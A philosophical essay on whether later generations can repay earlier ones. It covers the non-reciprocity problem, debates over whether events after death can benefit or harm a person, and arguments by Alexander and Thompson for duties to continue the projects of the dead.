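# Do later generations repay their predecessors by continuing their projects?

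## Why later generations seem unable to give anything back

Intergenerational justice is the part of political philosophy that deals with what people owe to those who live before or after them. Much of the dispute arises because later people seem to have nothing to offer in exchange. Joseph Addison gave the best-known version of this complaint in *The Spectator*, a London periodical, on 20 August 1714. His essay urges country gentlemen to plant trees, partly because England was felling its forests faster than they grew and the fleet would one day run short of timber. Addison remarks that the cunning and selfish laugh at anyone who brings posterity into such matters. He tells of an old college Fellow whose colleagues pressed him to agree to something for the good of their successors. The Fellow answered peevishly that we are always doing something for posterity, but "I would fain see Posterity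 do something for us".

Addison had no sympathy with the Fellow. Planting a few twigs costs almost nothing and does good to someone born fifty years later, he argued, so a man who is averse to it must have "a poor and base Heart". This appeals to generosity but does not dispute the Fellow's factual claim. Robert Goodin, in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), accepted that claim and used it to argue that no analysis of justice between generations can succeed if it is "cast even vaguely in terms of reciprocity". His own theory bases responsibility on vulnerability, so we have responsibilities to people our choices can hurt, even if we never promised them anything. Someone who follows Goodin can therefore accept the Fellow's facts and deny that they settle what the Fellow owes later generations.

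Others dispute the facts. In *Future Generations*, O'Neill (1993) quotes Goodin's passage as a good summary of the supposed problem, then uses examples from the history of science to argue that one generation's success depends on later generations. Knowing which generations the Fellow's complaint covers, and what would count as doing something for us, helps clarify their disagreement.

### Overlap, and the kinds of reciprocity

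"Generation" can mean an age group, such as the young, which people enter and leave, or a birth cohort, the people born within some span of years, who stay in it for life. Gentile and Sacconi (2026), in *Justice Across Generations*, insist on this distinction, and here the word means a cohort. Two generations overlap if some of their members are alive at the same time. A person born in 1990 will probably share several decades with people born in 2030, and none with people born in 2150. The future generations that do not overlap with ours are the indefinitely many cohorts whose members we will never meet. The old Fellow's case was less clear, since some of the successors he refused to help may well have been undergraduates already. Below, "predecessors" and "successors" are people whose lives do not overlap, unless stated otherwise.

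Reciprocity is direct when A benefits B and B benefits A in return. This is ordinary between overlapping generations, as when parents feed a child who looks after them forty years later. Reciprocity is indirect when it involves a third party, either because B benefits someone else in return or because someone other than B rewards A.

Indirect reciprocity can run down the generations or up them. *Asymmetrical Reciprocity in Intergenerational Justice* describes the descending form, usually illustrated by inheritance, as one in which A gives to B but B gives "back" to C. Gosseries (2008), in *Theories of intergenerational justice*, splits the idea into two maxims. Under the first, the present generation owes something to the next because it received something from the previous one. The second sets the amount owed at a stock of capital at least equivalent to the one it inherited, where "capital"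 includes institutions, technology, culture and the natural environment as well as machines and money. Pay-as-you-go pensions illustrate the ascending form. People of working age pay for retirees and expect the next generation of workers to pay for them in turn.

The descending form has well-known problems. A gift does not obviously create a debt, least of all to a third person. Its defenders answer, in Gosseries's reconstruction, that someone who enjoys what all earlier generations saved and passes nothing on is a free-rider. But the maxims don't cover a first generation, which inherited nothing and so could squander what it had. The same problem arises for every later generation, because each is the first to have the goods it invents or discovers. Gosseries also doubts that reciprocity captures what we think about justice even among contemporaries. Few of us believe that we owe care to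 a person with severe congenital disabilities because of what she has given or will give us, or that the amount we owe depends on it.

Even if these problems can be solved, neither form gives the old Fellow what he asked for. In the descending form he is the creditor, but the repayment goes to somebody else. In the ascending form later people pay earlier ones, but only because their lives overlap; nobody born in 2150 will contribute to the pension of anyone working today. Indirect reciprocity may explain why we have duties to our successors, but it does not show that they do anything for us.

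### The non-reciprocity problem

This matters most to philosophers who think that justice is, at bottom, a matter of exchange. In contractarian theories the rules of justice are those that rational people, each pursuing his or her own interests, would agree to. As the notes for Lancaster University's *IEP 511*, a course on environmental decision making, explain, these theories presuppose that the parties are roughly equal in power and in vulnerability. The reason is simple enough. If you can take whatever you want from me and I can do nothing to you, you have no motive to bargain. Now add the Fellow's observation, and an argument takes shape:

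1. People stand in relations of justice only with those who can benefit or harm them in return.
2. Successors can neither benefit nor harm their predecessors.
3. So predecessors owe their successors nothing as a matter of justice.

This is the non-reciprocity problem, and it troubles anyone who accepts the opening premise but dislikes the conclusion. It does not trouble utilitarians, because they aim at the greatest total welfare whether or not the people who enjoy it can give anything back.

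The second premise rests on an asymmetry of power. What people do in 2026 can shape the lives of people in 2150, but nothing that happens in 2150 can change the course of a life that ended in 2060. Power can shift between contemporaries, so that the weaker party in one decade may be the stronger in the next. Between people whose lives do not overlap, the imbalance is permanent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*. Earlier people can do more than use up later people's oil or warm their climate. They also influence what later people want, how many of them there will be, and which individuals they are, and later people have no such power over them. The encyclopedia gives the example of Erasmus, the European Union's student exchange scheme. The European Commission has found that more than a million babies may owe their existence to it, because their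 parents would probably never have met otherwise.

Gosseries points out that the lack of overlap between generations raises two problems for a theory of mutual advantage, which are easy to confuse. Benefits may not be able to flow in both directions, and nothing may hold each generation to its side of the arrangement, since a sanction requires somebody who is in a position to carry it out. Even if successors do benefit us, it doesn't follow that they could withhold the benefit if we treated them badly.

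John Rawls's theory of justice shows how hard it is to remove the asymmetry between generations by argument. Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it, but he assumed that those choosing all live at the same time. Such people have no selfish reason to save anything for later generations. In Gentile and Sacconi's account, Rawls first dealt with this problem by supposing that the parties care about their descendants, as heads of families do. Brian Barry objected that a principle of justice should not depend on parental feeling. Rawls later dropped the supposition and had each generation choose the rate of saving that it would have wanted earlier generations to follow. This rule applies equally to every generation, but their power remains unequal because, as David Heyd noted, if one generation ignores the rule, later ones can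 do nothing to put it right.

McCormick (2009), in *Intergenerational Justice and the Non‐reciprocity Problem*, tries to solve the problem another way, by appealing to the facts that generations overlap continuously and that the old depend on the young. These facts do give the young some power over the old. People born in 2030, for example, could refuse to look after people born in 1970. But a person born in 2150 cannot refuse anything to anyone alive in 2026, and could only put pressure on them through the generations in between, each of which would have to care what the next will do. That may be possible, but the two facts alone do not establish it.

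### Three ways in which successors might still benefit us

The second premise is weaker than it looks, because it is possible to benefit someone without causing a change in their life. Philosophers have suggested three ways later generations might benefit us. They differ in when the benefit arrives and in what one must believe to accept it. A single case illustrates these differences.

Suppose a cancer researcher who is fifty in 2026 works out how one kind of tumour escapes the immune system. She knows that nobody can turn the finding into a treatment until several other discoveries have been made. She dies in 2060. People born after her death complete the work, and the first patient recovers in 2106.

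One suggestion is that these people benefit her by what they do. She wanted her finding to lead to a cure, and in 2106 it does. This would be a posthumous benefit, which is possible only if events after her death can advance or set back interests she had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as the possible exception to the rule that remote future people cannot affect us. If the exception is genuine, later generations can also harm her, since throwing away her data unread would set back the same interest that the team of 2106 advances.

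Whether there are posthumous benefits depends on what makes a life go well. Derek Parfit set out three families of theories of well-being in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonists hold that only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life better, which rules out posthumous benefits. The researcher feels nothing in 2106, so the cure does nothing for her. Epicurus and Lucretius gave the classical statement of this view. Desire theorists hold that a life goes better when the person gets what he or she wants. The researcher wanted a cure, not just the feeling of having found one, so on the simplest version of the theory the events of 2106 benefit her. A desire theorist can avoid this conclusion by requiring that the person still be alive when the desire comes true. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people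 whether or not they enjoy or want them. Whether this allows posthumous benefits depends largely on what is on the list and on whether an achievement includes its later results. Arguments for posthumous benefits go back at least to Aristotle's discussion of whether the fortunes of descendants can affect the dead.

Later generations might instead give the researcher an evaluative benefit during her lifetime. She goes to her laboratory in 2026 because she expects that somebody will one day use what she finds. Without that expectation, much of the work might seem pointless to her, however well she did it. Samuel Scheffler, the philosopher most closely associated with this idea, believes that a great many activities depend in this way on there being people after us. The idea assumes that a good part of her work's worth comes from later use, which is open to question, since she may also enjoy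 the puzzles, the company and the respect of her colleagues. On a modest reading, successors support her *confidence* that the work is worth doing, which even a hedonist can count as a benefit because confidence is pleasant. On a bolder reading, they help make the work worth doing, whatever she believes.

The last suggestion is that the prospect of later generations helps to pay the researcher's salary. Her laboratory is funded partly because of what people are expected to buy, use or repay later on. A drug company hopes for future patients, and a government borrows in the expectation of future taxpayers. Fausto Corvino's *Why we need future generations* (2023) makes this the main reason why living people need those who are still unborn, whose expected existence keeps the economy directed towards the future and its capital intact. This economic benefit reaches the researcher in 2026, as wages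 and equipment, and counting it as a benefit requires no particular theory of well-being. But the argument does require that expected demand from the distant future affects investment today, and for strictly private investors the effect may be small. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, £100 payable in eighty years is worth about £2 now. A firm that could earn nothing from her finding before 2106 would be unlikely to hire her for that sale alone, so the argument depends on public money and on the successive lenders and buyers between her time and theirs. Wiseman's *On synchronic direct intergenerational reciprocity* (2025) also denies that the relation Corvino describes is the one that theories of justice as reciprocity call for.

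The researcher could receive some of the three benefits without the others. Suppose that she dies in 2060 as before, and that a week later an unforeseen comet kills everyone on Earth. She has had her salary and a working life full of confidence in its purpose, but she loses the posthumous benefit and whatever worth her work would have drawn from the cure. Suppose instead that in 2026 everybody becomes wrongly convinced that humanity will die out by 2070. Her funders withdraw and she loses heart, yet in 2106 somebody finds her old notebooks and uses them to cure the disease. Her successors have done just what she had hoped for, but she has had neither the wages nor the confidence. In both cases, her wages and confidence depend on what people in 2026 believe about the future, not on what actually happens. They are therefore an awkward basis for calling the people of 2106 her benefactors.

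## Whether events after death can benefit or harm the person who died

Unlike the cancer researcher's wages and confidence, a posthumous benefit would depend on what people do in 2106, so it looks more like something that later people give her. In the first book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle hesitates over whether such benefits exist. He starts from Solon's advice to call nobody happy before seeing how his life ends. He remarks that even death may not settle the matter, because people think that good and evil can befall a dead man just as they can befall a living man who is unaware of them. His examples are honours and dishonours, and the fortunes of children and later descendants. He thinks it would be odd if a dead man became happy and wretched by turns as his family's luck changed, but also odd if what happened to his children made no difference to him. He concludes that such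 events do affect the dead, but too slightly to make a happy person unhappy or an unhappy one happy.

Scarre (2013), in *The vulnerability of the dead*, considers whether events after death can harm a person through the example of King Priam of Troy, whom Aristotle describes as a prosperous man who met disaster in old age. Priam lived to see the Greeks kill his children and destroy his city. Suppose he had died a little earlier, while their fleet was still at sea and nobody in Troy suspected anything. He would have escaped the grief, but Scarre finds it hard to believe that all would have been well with him, because everything he had spent his life building was about to fall and he would have died wrongly believing it was safe.

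### Feinberg's argument

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, turned this intuition into an argument. His 1974 paper on the rights of animals and unborn generations may contain the first extended discussion of posthumous harm in Western philosophy, according to Heathwood (2026), in *Posthumous Harm*, and a paper of 1977 took the idea further. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. An event can harm someone who never learns of it and never feels its effects.
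2. To harm someone is to set back one of his or her interests.
3. Some of a person's interests are in how things go in the world, not in having certain experiences.
4. Some of those things go well or badly only after the person has died.
5. So an event after someone's death can harm that person.

If it can, then it can presumably benefit the person too, since an event that sets back an interest might instead have advanced it.

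Feinberg supports the first premise by imagining that someone spreads lies about him among hundreds of people in a remote part of the country. They come to despise him, but he never hears of it. He thinks the lies harm him anyway, because he has an interest in having a good reputation as well as in not feeling hurt. Thomas Nagel similarly describes a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back but are always polite to his face. Robert Nozick imagines a machine that stimulates a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel while she floats in a tank. Many people think that actually writing the novel would be a better life, even though it would feel the same.

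Anyone who rejects the first premise accepts the experience requirement, which holds that an event is good or bad for a person only if it affects their experience. This requirement has some appeal of its own. Shelly Kagan asked how something could really benefit a person if it never touches her.

The second premise relies on Feinberg's account of an interest as a stake in something. You have an interest in your firm's success if you stand to gain or lose by it. For the third premise he borrows a distinction from the moral philosopher W. D. Ross. *Fulfilment* of a want means that what the person wanted has come about, while *satisfaction* is the contentment people usually feel when they believe it has. Either can occur without the other. Someone may get the job he wanted and find no joy in it, and someone else may die content because her family hid from her that her business had failed. Feinberg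 argues that fulfilment is what matters to our interests. (Many later writers speak of the "satisfaction" of desires when they mean what Ross called fulfilment. Here "fulfilment" keeps Ross's meaning.) The fourth premise is hardly controversial, since people make wills.

These premises do not quite yield the conclusion, because an interest may stop being anybody's when the person dies, and then nothing could set it back afterwards. Feinberg answers with two cases. In the first, something badly damages a man's interests just before he dies, but others conceal it from him and he dies content. In the second, he dies content and the damage comes shortly afterwards. Feinberg asks why death should protect the man in the second case if ignorance does not protect him in the first.

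David Boonin's *Dead Wrong* (2019), the fullest recent defence of posthumous harm, bases its case on people's desires. Boonin opens with Clyfford Still, an abstract expressionist painter who wanted his work either kept together in a single museum or locked away from the public. Still got his wish about thirty years after his death, and Boonin thinks that this was good for him. Timmerman's review of the book, *David Boonin* (2022), summarises Boonin's argument as follows. Unfelt harm is possible, and if it is, then frustrating a person's desire is a way of harming that person. If so, acts after a person's death can harm them, because people have desires about what will happen after they die.

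Boonin's main example of unfelt harm is a couple, Bob and Carol, who have agreed to be monogamous. Carol has an affair that Bob never discovers and that never affects his experience. Boonin compares Bob with Rob, whose life is identical except that his partner is faithful, and expects most readers to think that Rob's life goes better. He argues that Bob's frustrated desire best explains this judgement. Chan (2023), in *David Boonin, Dead Wrong*, doubts that he has ruled out the alternatives, since honest relationships may be good for people whether or not they want them. But she observes that this explanation would still allow events after death to harm us. If honesty or a good name is good for us in its own right, later events could deprive us of it.

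### Whether there is anyone left to harm

Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist death has not come, and when it has come we do not exist. The same reasoning applies to whatever happens after death. It relies on the principle that something can be bad in itself for a person at a given time only if the person exists at that time. The qualifier "in itself" allows the cause of a harm to precede its victim. For example, a company that dumps toxic waste near a house may harm a child born there two years later. The principle excludes harm that occurs when there is nobody to undergo it.

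Ernest Partridge pressed this objection against Feinberg in 1981. On Feinberg's own definition, a person who has an interest in something stands to gain or lose by it. The dead can do neither, because nothing can now change their lives. So the interest ends with the person, even if the thing she cared about continues. Partridge contrasted the dead with people not yet born, who also do not exist now but have something at stake in our decisions, because what we do can change how their lives will go. If he is right, predecessors can benefit successors but successors can never benefit predecessors, which is the asymmetry behind the non-reciprocity problem.

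Partridge could find no logical difference between libel against a dead man and libel that never affects a living man in any way, so he accepted that neither man is harmed. He suspected that people resist this conclusion because they never fully adopt the terms of the example. They keep imagining that the victim might hear of the lies, or they judge his position from outside, using knowledge he lacks. Partridge still thought it wrong to defame the dead, but for reasons other than harm to them.

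Joan Callahan (1987) and James Stacey Taylor (2012) also deny posthumous harm. Heathwood lists both as supporters of the experience requirement, and Taylor argues for his conclusion partly by defending hedonism. His position is consistent, but readers who reject hedonism will want a separate argument. Luper (2004), in *Posthumous harm*, objects that if later events cannot harm us, it would be irrational to care how our projects and reputations fare after we die. That seems too strong, because a mother can want her daughter to be well in fifty years for the daughter's sake, without supposing that this will make her own life go better. Luper's objection has more force for reputation, because it is hard to want a good posthumous reputation for anyone's sake but one's own.

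Philosophers who accept posthumous harm need to say who is harmed. Feinberg first suggested that the interests themselves are harmed, since they can outlast the person. He gave this up in 1984 because it seemed to treat each interest as "a little person in its own right". Daniel Sperling proposed a non-material "Human Subject" that exists at all times, and Christopher Frugé suggested that people continue after death as abstract objects. It is hard to see how a person could become an abstract object, or how anything could be good or bad for such an object. Frugé now prefers the view that later events can be bad for someone at a time when neither the person nor any substitute exists. This amounts to rejecting Epicurus's principle.

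George Pitcher gave an adequate answer in 1984. As *How to conceive the dignity of the dead* recounts, he distinguished between describing a dead person as she is now, "mouldering, perhaps, in a grave", and describing her as she was when she was alive. Nothing can benefit or harm the remains. But the researcher who went to her laboratory in 2026 did exist, and on Pitcher's view the cure of 2106 is good for her as she was then. Feinberg came to agree, and this is now the standard account. As Scarre points out, it claims that harmful events can occur after a person's death, not that a dead person can be in a worse condition than before. The objection that the dead have no condition at all therefore doesn't refute it.

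### When the benefit or harm takes place

If the cure of 2106 benefits the living researcher, the benefit seems to come before its cause, and critics have accused Pitcher and Feinberg of believing in backward causation. Heathwood answers with the example of Mia, who lights a cigarette and announces that it is the last she will ever smoke. Five years later she smokes another. The second cigarette makes it true that the first was not her last, but it does not change the first cigarette. In the same way, the cure makes it true that the desire the researcher had in 2026 would be fulfilled. On Feinberg's view this was true all along, though nobody could have known it.

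Taylor accepts that this sort of dependence is generally unproblematic but thinks that defenders still have to show that it is unproblematic in the case of harm. Heathwood believes they can, given the principle that having a desire at a particular time is bad for a person at that time if the world will frustrate it. If a man wanted to be cremated and his family buries him, the burial makes it true that he had such a desire while he was alive, and the principle implies that he was worse off for having it. Neither step involves causation. Boonin compares the case with Carol's affair, which harms Bob the moment it begins even if he is on the other side of the world, where no physical cause could reach him instantly. Timmerman thinks the comparison is sound but wonders whether it should lead us to doubt the desire theory rather than accept posthumous harm.

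Callahan objected that if an undertaker's negligence harms a man at a time before the man's death, then the undertaker was apparently to blame before he had done anything wrong. Raymond Belliotti replied that we can blame the undertaker from the moment of his negligence and still say that the harm occurred earlier. Walter Ott, in Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead*, gives a symmetrical case in which a king's economic policy in 1900 causes Mrs White's laundromat to fail in 2020. If timing does not matter, it seems that the king thwarted her interests before she had any. A defender of Pitcher can probably accept this case. The king acted in 1900, but the harm falls in the years when Mrs White cared about her laundromat, much as the toxic waste harms the child only after its birth.

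The more serious disagreement is about what harm is. Walter Glannon and Christopher Belshaw hold that harming a person means changing their body or mind for the worse. Nothing that happens in 2106 does this to the researcher, so on their definition posthumous harm is impossible. Their definition also implies that Carol's affair does not harm Bob, which many people will find harder to accept. Fred Feldman suggested avoiding the dispute by saying that an event is bad for a person overall if she would have had a better life without it. This might be true of events after her death even if "harm" is the wrong word for them. Similarly, if later people's work was good for the researcher, they would have done something for her, whatever we call it.

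Even philosophers who believe in posthumous benefits disagree about when they occur. If the researcher benefits while she has the desire, then she is better off in 2026 because of a recovery eighty years later, though people do not usually think they have got what they want until it happens. If she benefits when the desired event happens, the benefit occurs in 2106, when she does not exist. This second rule also gives strange results for living people. Heathwood imagines Fabienne, a new fan of the Los Angeles Dodgers, who learns that the team played in the 2018 World Series and wishes that they had won. They lost, so on this rule their defeat was bad for her in 2018, before she took any interest in baseball. The general problem of dating benefits remains open. Choo (2025) observes in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* that objective-list theories easily date benefits to the times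 when people have the goods in question, whereas the desire theory gives no clear answer.

Another view is that posthumous benefits have no date. Nagel said something like this about the misfortune of dying. Not everything good or bad for us can be undated, since a headache is bad for someone while it lasts, and Heathwood thinks that making an exception only for posthumous events looks ad hoc. Still, the lack of a date may matter less than it seems. We can compare the researcher's life in a world where the cure arrives to her life in a world where it never does, and judge one better without naming the day on which it became better. But we would need a reason for that judgement. On the desire theory, the reason would be that she wanted the cure, and not everything a person wants affects their own good.

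### Which desires count

Derek Parfit gave the standard example, often called the stranger on the train. You meet a stranger who has what people believe to be a fatal disease. You feel for her and strongly want her to recover. You never meet again, and she later recovers without your knowing. On the simplest desire theory, her recovery makes *your* life go better. Parfit found this implausible, and most readers agree. Nobody dies in the story, so the difficulty also arises for events during a person's life, but some ways of avoiding it would rule out posthumous benefit and harm as well.

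Parfit recommended that desire theorists count only desires about one's own life. Mark Overvold wanted a much stricter rule, which counts a desire only if the thing desired could not happen at a time when the person did not exist. This excludes the case of the stranger and every posthumous benefit. Philosophers disagree about how to apply Parfit's own restriction. Belshaw doubts that if someone devotes years to saving Venice, the city's survival centuries after her death is good *for her*, however much she gave up for it. He says the same about someone who spends years looking for a cure for lung cancer. Scarre replies that Belshaw keeps returning to the fact that the person's experience would be the same either way, which his opponents never denied.

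Boonin counts a desire if its object is relevant to the person's life, and explains what makes it relevant. Heathwood mentions another possibility, which is to count aims but not mere wishes. The cancer researcher spent decades on her finding, so its success is the success of something she did, whereas you did nothing to bring about the stranger's recovery. The distinction seems right, and it limits what successors can do for her. Somebody who reads about the tumour in a newspaper and hopes for a cure gains nothing in 2106, however strong the hope. The researcher benefits, but only if the people who find the cure build on her work. If a rival team cures the disease without using her work, the patients do just as well, but her own project has still failed.

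Desires that people later give up raise a further question. Richard Brandt imagined that his six-year-old son wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday but no longer wants to when he turns fifty. It seems absurd that staying at home would harm him. A rule that a desire counts only if the person still has it when it is fulfilled would explain this, but it would also exclude posthumous benefits altogether, because no one has desires after death.

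Boonin draws a finer distinction, between conditional and unconditional desires. Many desires are conditional on their own persistence, as when I want to go for a walk this evening only if I still feel like it then. If the boy's desire was like this, it lapsed when he lost interest. Other desires are unconditional, as when a Buddhist wants to remain one in old age even if her convictions change. Boonin accepts that frustrating an unconditional desire harms a person even after she has changed her mind, but he says that it makes her life as a whole go worse without making the rest of it go worse. Desires about what happens after death are almost always unconditional. People who want to be cremated, for example, don't make this depend on still wanting it when the time comes.

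Asker (2024), in *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires*, thinks this answers only part of the worry. Some people find it implausible that frustrating a desire you have abandoned harms you in any sense, and distinguishing the whole of a life from the rest of it does not answer their objection. She favours a rule that discounts a desire if the person changes her mind, but not if she loses it involuntarily, as she does when she dies. Heathwood sees a problem with this kind of rule. If Brandt's son lost his enthusiasm for roller coasters through a blow to the head, it still seems that we may ignore that earlier enthusiasm on his fiftieth birthday. Asker treats sudden cognitive impairment, like death, as an involuntary loss, so her rule appears to count the son's desire.

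The two approaches give different results if the cancer researcher changes her mind before she dies. Suppose that in 2050 she decides medicine should concentrate on prevention and no longer wants anyone to pursue her finding. If her original desire was unconditional, the cure of 2106 still makes her life as a whole go better on Boonin's account, but on Asker's rule it does nothing for her. Asker's answer seems better, because it would be strange to honour a scientist by completing a project she had come to regard as a mistake.

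### The film director

Suppose a director makes nine films between 1965 and 1985. Cinemas drop each one within a week, critics ridicule them, and she dies poor in 1990, certain that her career was a failure. In 2015 an archive restores the films, and critics now rank them among the best of their time. Does this recognition do her any good?

A hedonist will say that the restoration did not benefit the director, because her days were as miserable as they would have been if the films had rotted in a warehouse. Feldman proposed a hybrid theory on which only pleasures are good for us, but a pleasure is worth more if what we take pleasure in is true. If the director had enjoyed thinking that people would one day love her work, the restoration would have made that enjoyment more valuable. She died without any such hope, so there is little pleasure for the restoration to make more valuable.

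On the desire theory, the answer depends on what she wanted. If she wanted good critics to admire her films, her desire was fulfilled in 2015. If she wanted success so that somebody would pay for a tenth film, it was not. Scarre considers a similar case, a despairing painter called Vin Gough, and admits that it sounds strained to say that a fame he never suspected made his life better. But if the painter instead works confidently for a posterity that he expects to appreciate him, Scarre has no doubt that later recognition is good for him. He explains that success in one's aims is one of several components of well-being, but in the first version the painter's misery is so great that we hardly notice anything else.

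The objective-list theory gives a more complicated answer. Suppose achievement is on the list. In *Eudaimonia and Kleos*, an article about legacy whose main example is Van Gogh, Ben-Porath argues that recognition is not part of an achievement, because achievements are difficult and a dead artist puts no effort into becoming famous. If so, the director's achievement was complete in 1985, and the archivists discovered it without adding to it. If fame or honour is on the list in its own right, then they did give her something, though the theory does not explain why fame should be good for a person who knows nothing of it. And if false beliefs are bad for people, as some versions of the theory imply, the restoration did her a little harm, because she died believing that nobody would ever admire her films and the archivists made that belief false.

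Perfectionists, who hold that a good life consists in developing one's human capacities, usually think of these capacities as individual. On that view the restoration adds nothing, since the director has no capacities left to exercise. Ben-Porath instead proposes that human nature is social, so that how other people regard us can be part of our flourishing even after we die. In support, he compares Van Gogh's life, with its posthumous glory, to that of "Van Fogh", who was just as wretched and whom everyone forgot, but who once ate an extra slice of pie. Most people would choose Van Gogh's life. That shows that they value something besides pleasure, but it may not show that they think Van Gogh was better off, since they may just prefer to have given the world those paintings.

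Under the objective-list theory, the cancer researcher has a stronger claim than the director to have benefited after death. The director had finished her films, and later generations only had to watch them. The researcher's finding was one step towards a treatment, and whether it was a breakthrough or a dead end depends on what others do with it. Whether someone achieved something can therefore remain unsettled long after they die.

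### What later people could repay

If posthumous benefits and harms exist, they might be small, as Aristotle believed, or there might be no limit to how far later events could raise or lower the value of a life. Kultgen, in *Posthumous Repugnancy*, considers a woman whose life was excellent. If posthumous harm exists, she could suffer slight harms for so long after her death that her life turns out not to have been worth living. Kultgen thinks we should reject posthumous harm to avoid this result. Someone who accepts posthumous harm needs a reason to think it is limited, and Scarre offers one. Priam would probably have cared less about Troy's fate a century after his death than a year after it, so its destruction a century later would have been less bad for him. But a poet who longs for immortal fame may not care less about the distant future. A desire theorist could add that death fixes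 the number and strength of a person's desires and so caps the total benefit or harm. This works only if repeatedly frustrating the same desire, such as the desire never to be slandered, does not add to the harm each time.

None of these arguments will persuade a hedonist. Timmerman thinks that Boonin's argument will persuade mainly people who already find desire theories attractive, and there is no agreed theory of well-being to settle the dispute. We also can't easily choose a theory first and then apply it, because people choose a theory partly on the basis of their views about posthumous harm. Bramble and Partridge take the oddity of posthumous harm as evidence for the experience requirement, while Feinberg's followers take the case of the betrayed man as evidence against it.

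On non-hedonist theories, successors can repay some of their predecessors by continuing what they began. Chan notes that our actions affect which people will exist in the future but not who existed in the past, so there is no doubt about whose life this benefit improves, as there is with benefits to successors. But only people whose aims reach beyond their deaths can receive it. Scarre imagines a selfish Priam who cares about Troy only as long as it keeps him comfortable. The sack of the city after his death does him no harm, so its prosperity would do him no good either. If recognition is good for people whether or not they want it, posterity could still honour such a man, but it could not continue a project that he never had. Addison's college Fellow, who resented doing anything for those who came after him, may have been in the same position. If he had no aims that outlived him, he was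 right that posterity would do nothing for him, though this would not be true of colleagues who had planted trees.

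## Whether the living owe it to the dead to continue their projects

Later generations can repay earlier ones only if they owe them something. Suppose that people born long after the Fellow's colleagues look after the trees those colleagues planted, and that this is good for the planters. It may still be only a kindness. Watering a neighbour's roses while he is away also does him good, but it repays him only if the person watering them already owed him something.

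### Projects that need successors

O'Neill argues that later people help to settle whether our work succeeds, and so how well our lives have gone. Gregor Mendel, for example, published his experiments with peas in 1866 and died in 1884, when hardly anyone had noticed them. Botanists rediscovered his results in 1900 and built genetics on them. O'Neill's argument partly supports a duty to continue the projects of the dead. He concludes that we owe it to past people as well as future ones to try to make sure later people can appreciate and add to the achievements of science and art. He also thought that commercial pressure was already weakening scientists' sense of their own history.

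But being able to benefit someone does not oblige us to do so. A rich reader could make an unknown novelist's career by ordering ten thousand copies of her book, but she has no right to expect it of him. The botanists of 1900 owed Mendel acknowledgement once they had found his paper, but it is harder to believe that they had a duty to him to look for it.

Gregory Alexander, an American professor of property law, thinks that dependence can create a duty between members of the same community. On his theory, owners have obligations to their communities, which include the dead and the unborn. Each generation must leave the next the basic material conditions for carrying on the projects it hands down, along with whatever a particular project needs. In return, each generation owes it to its predecessors to accept the projects they pass on and try, within reason, to carry them forward. His reason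 is that the continuation of a long project is part of its creators' flourishing, and they depend on their successors to continue it.

A village might spend forty years building up a collection of local seeds and leave it to its children, with a greenhouse and some money. On Alexander's view, the children would have to take the collection on and make a reasonable attempt to keep it going, even if seeds didn't interest them. The duty is defeasible, meaning that a stronger reason can override it. The children could presumably stop if the upkeep came to cost more than the village school, or if a national seed bank made the collection pointless. They could also stop if their parents turned out to have stolen the seeds. And if the founders had come to see the collection as a mistake before they died, the children would have little left to honour.

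The weak point in Alexander's argument is that people can make themselves depend on others without asking them. If I start a cathedral that will take three centuries, my success depends on people who never agreed to build it. The dead have also left far more projects than the living could continue. The argument works better where successors have already taken something. Children who ate from the seed collection for years and then let it rot look more like debtors than children who received only a request.

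### What people ask of their own successors

Janna Thompson, an Australian political philosopher, derives duties to the dead from demands that living people themselves make. The University of Notre Dame's *Janna Thompson’s “Identity and Obligation in a Transgenerational Polity”* gives long extracts from her argument, which starts from what she calls lifetime-transcending interests. These are interests in things that existed before a person's life or may exist after it, such as a grandmother's interest in her grandchildren's old age or a citizen's interest in having an old national wrong put right. Thompson relies only on the interests people had while they were alive, not on the claim that events after death can harm the dead, which she regards as extremely problematic.

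Her example is Aunt Mabel, a fundamentalist Christian who wants a Christian burial with all her organs intact. Her only surviving relative is an atheist who believes in organ donation and cremation without ceremony. Mabel will not know what he does. But he has wishes about his own body, and he thinks it reasonable to demand that those who survive him respect them. The reasoning then runs:

1. He demands that his successors respect certain wishes of his after he has died.
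2. This demand is reasonable only if there is a general practice of respecting such wishes.
3. He cannot fairly rely on the practice for himself and exempt himself when it is his turn to comply.
4. So he should, in most circumstances, bury Mabel as she asked.

Ernest Partridge, who denied that the dead can be harmed, defended a similar practice by arguing that living people benefit from stable institutions that carry out wills. In an earlier article, *Inherited Obligations and Generational Continuity* (1999), Thompson distinguishes her view from his by insisting that the living have a moral obligation as well as an interest. If the nephew can cremate Mabel secretly, nobody's confidence in burial customs will suffer, so Partridge's argument gives him little reason not to. Thompson's argument still gives him a reason, because he would not accept the same treatment from his own survivors merely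 because they could hide it.

A person who asks nothing of his successors might try to escape the argument by saying that they can do what they like with his body and he will do what he likes with Mabel's. Thompson thinks that such people are rarer than they appear. Even a millionaire who buys great paintings to lock them away relies on other people continuing to value an artistic heritage, since otherwise there would be no triumph in hiding them. A miser wants money rather than coloured string because he expects others to go on treating money as valuable. These examples suggest that few people's interests end at death, but they do not show that the miser demands anything of posterity. He may only be predicting that people will still want money, and making a prediction does not give him a duty to anyone.

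It is also uncertain how much the argument requires of the rest of us. Thompson applies it to slander. People want their survivors not to tell malicious lies about them, both because lies could damage the causes and people they care about and because they want their efforts properly appreciated. Without some assurance of this, they could not pursue long projects with confidence. But she adds that this demand only forbids survivors to wreck the dead person's projects and ideals by lying, and does not oblige them to carry on those projects or uphold those ideals. The 1999 article also allows that some demands on posterity are unfair or unrealistic, and that other considerations can outweigh even a reasonable one. Consistency therefore most securely supports a duty of restraint. A duty to continue the village's seed collection would need further support, because many people expect others to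 respect their burial wishes but do not expect their grandchildren to take over their hobbies.

Thompson goes further with shared inheritances. She imagines a city whose earlier inhabitants spent heavily to preserve historic buildings for later generations and made that intention clear. The present inhabitants pull the buildings down because they prefer shopping malls and housing. Their children never get the chance to value the buildings, and Thompson counts this as a harm to them even if they never feel the loss. Thompson reports that Annette Baier, a moral philosopher from New Zealand, held that people who fail to pass on public goods they have inherited can be blamed both for harming their descendants and for not carrying out their forebears' intentions.

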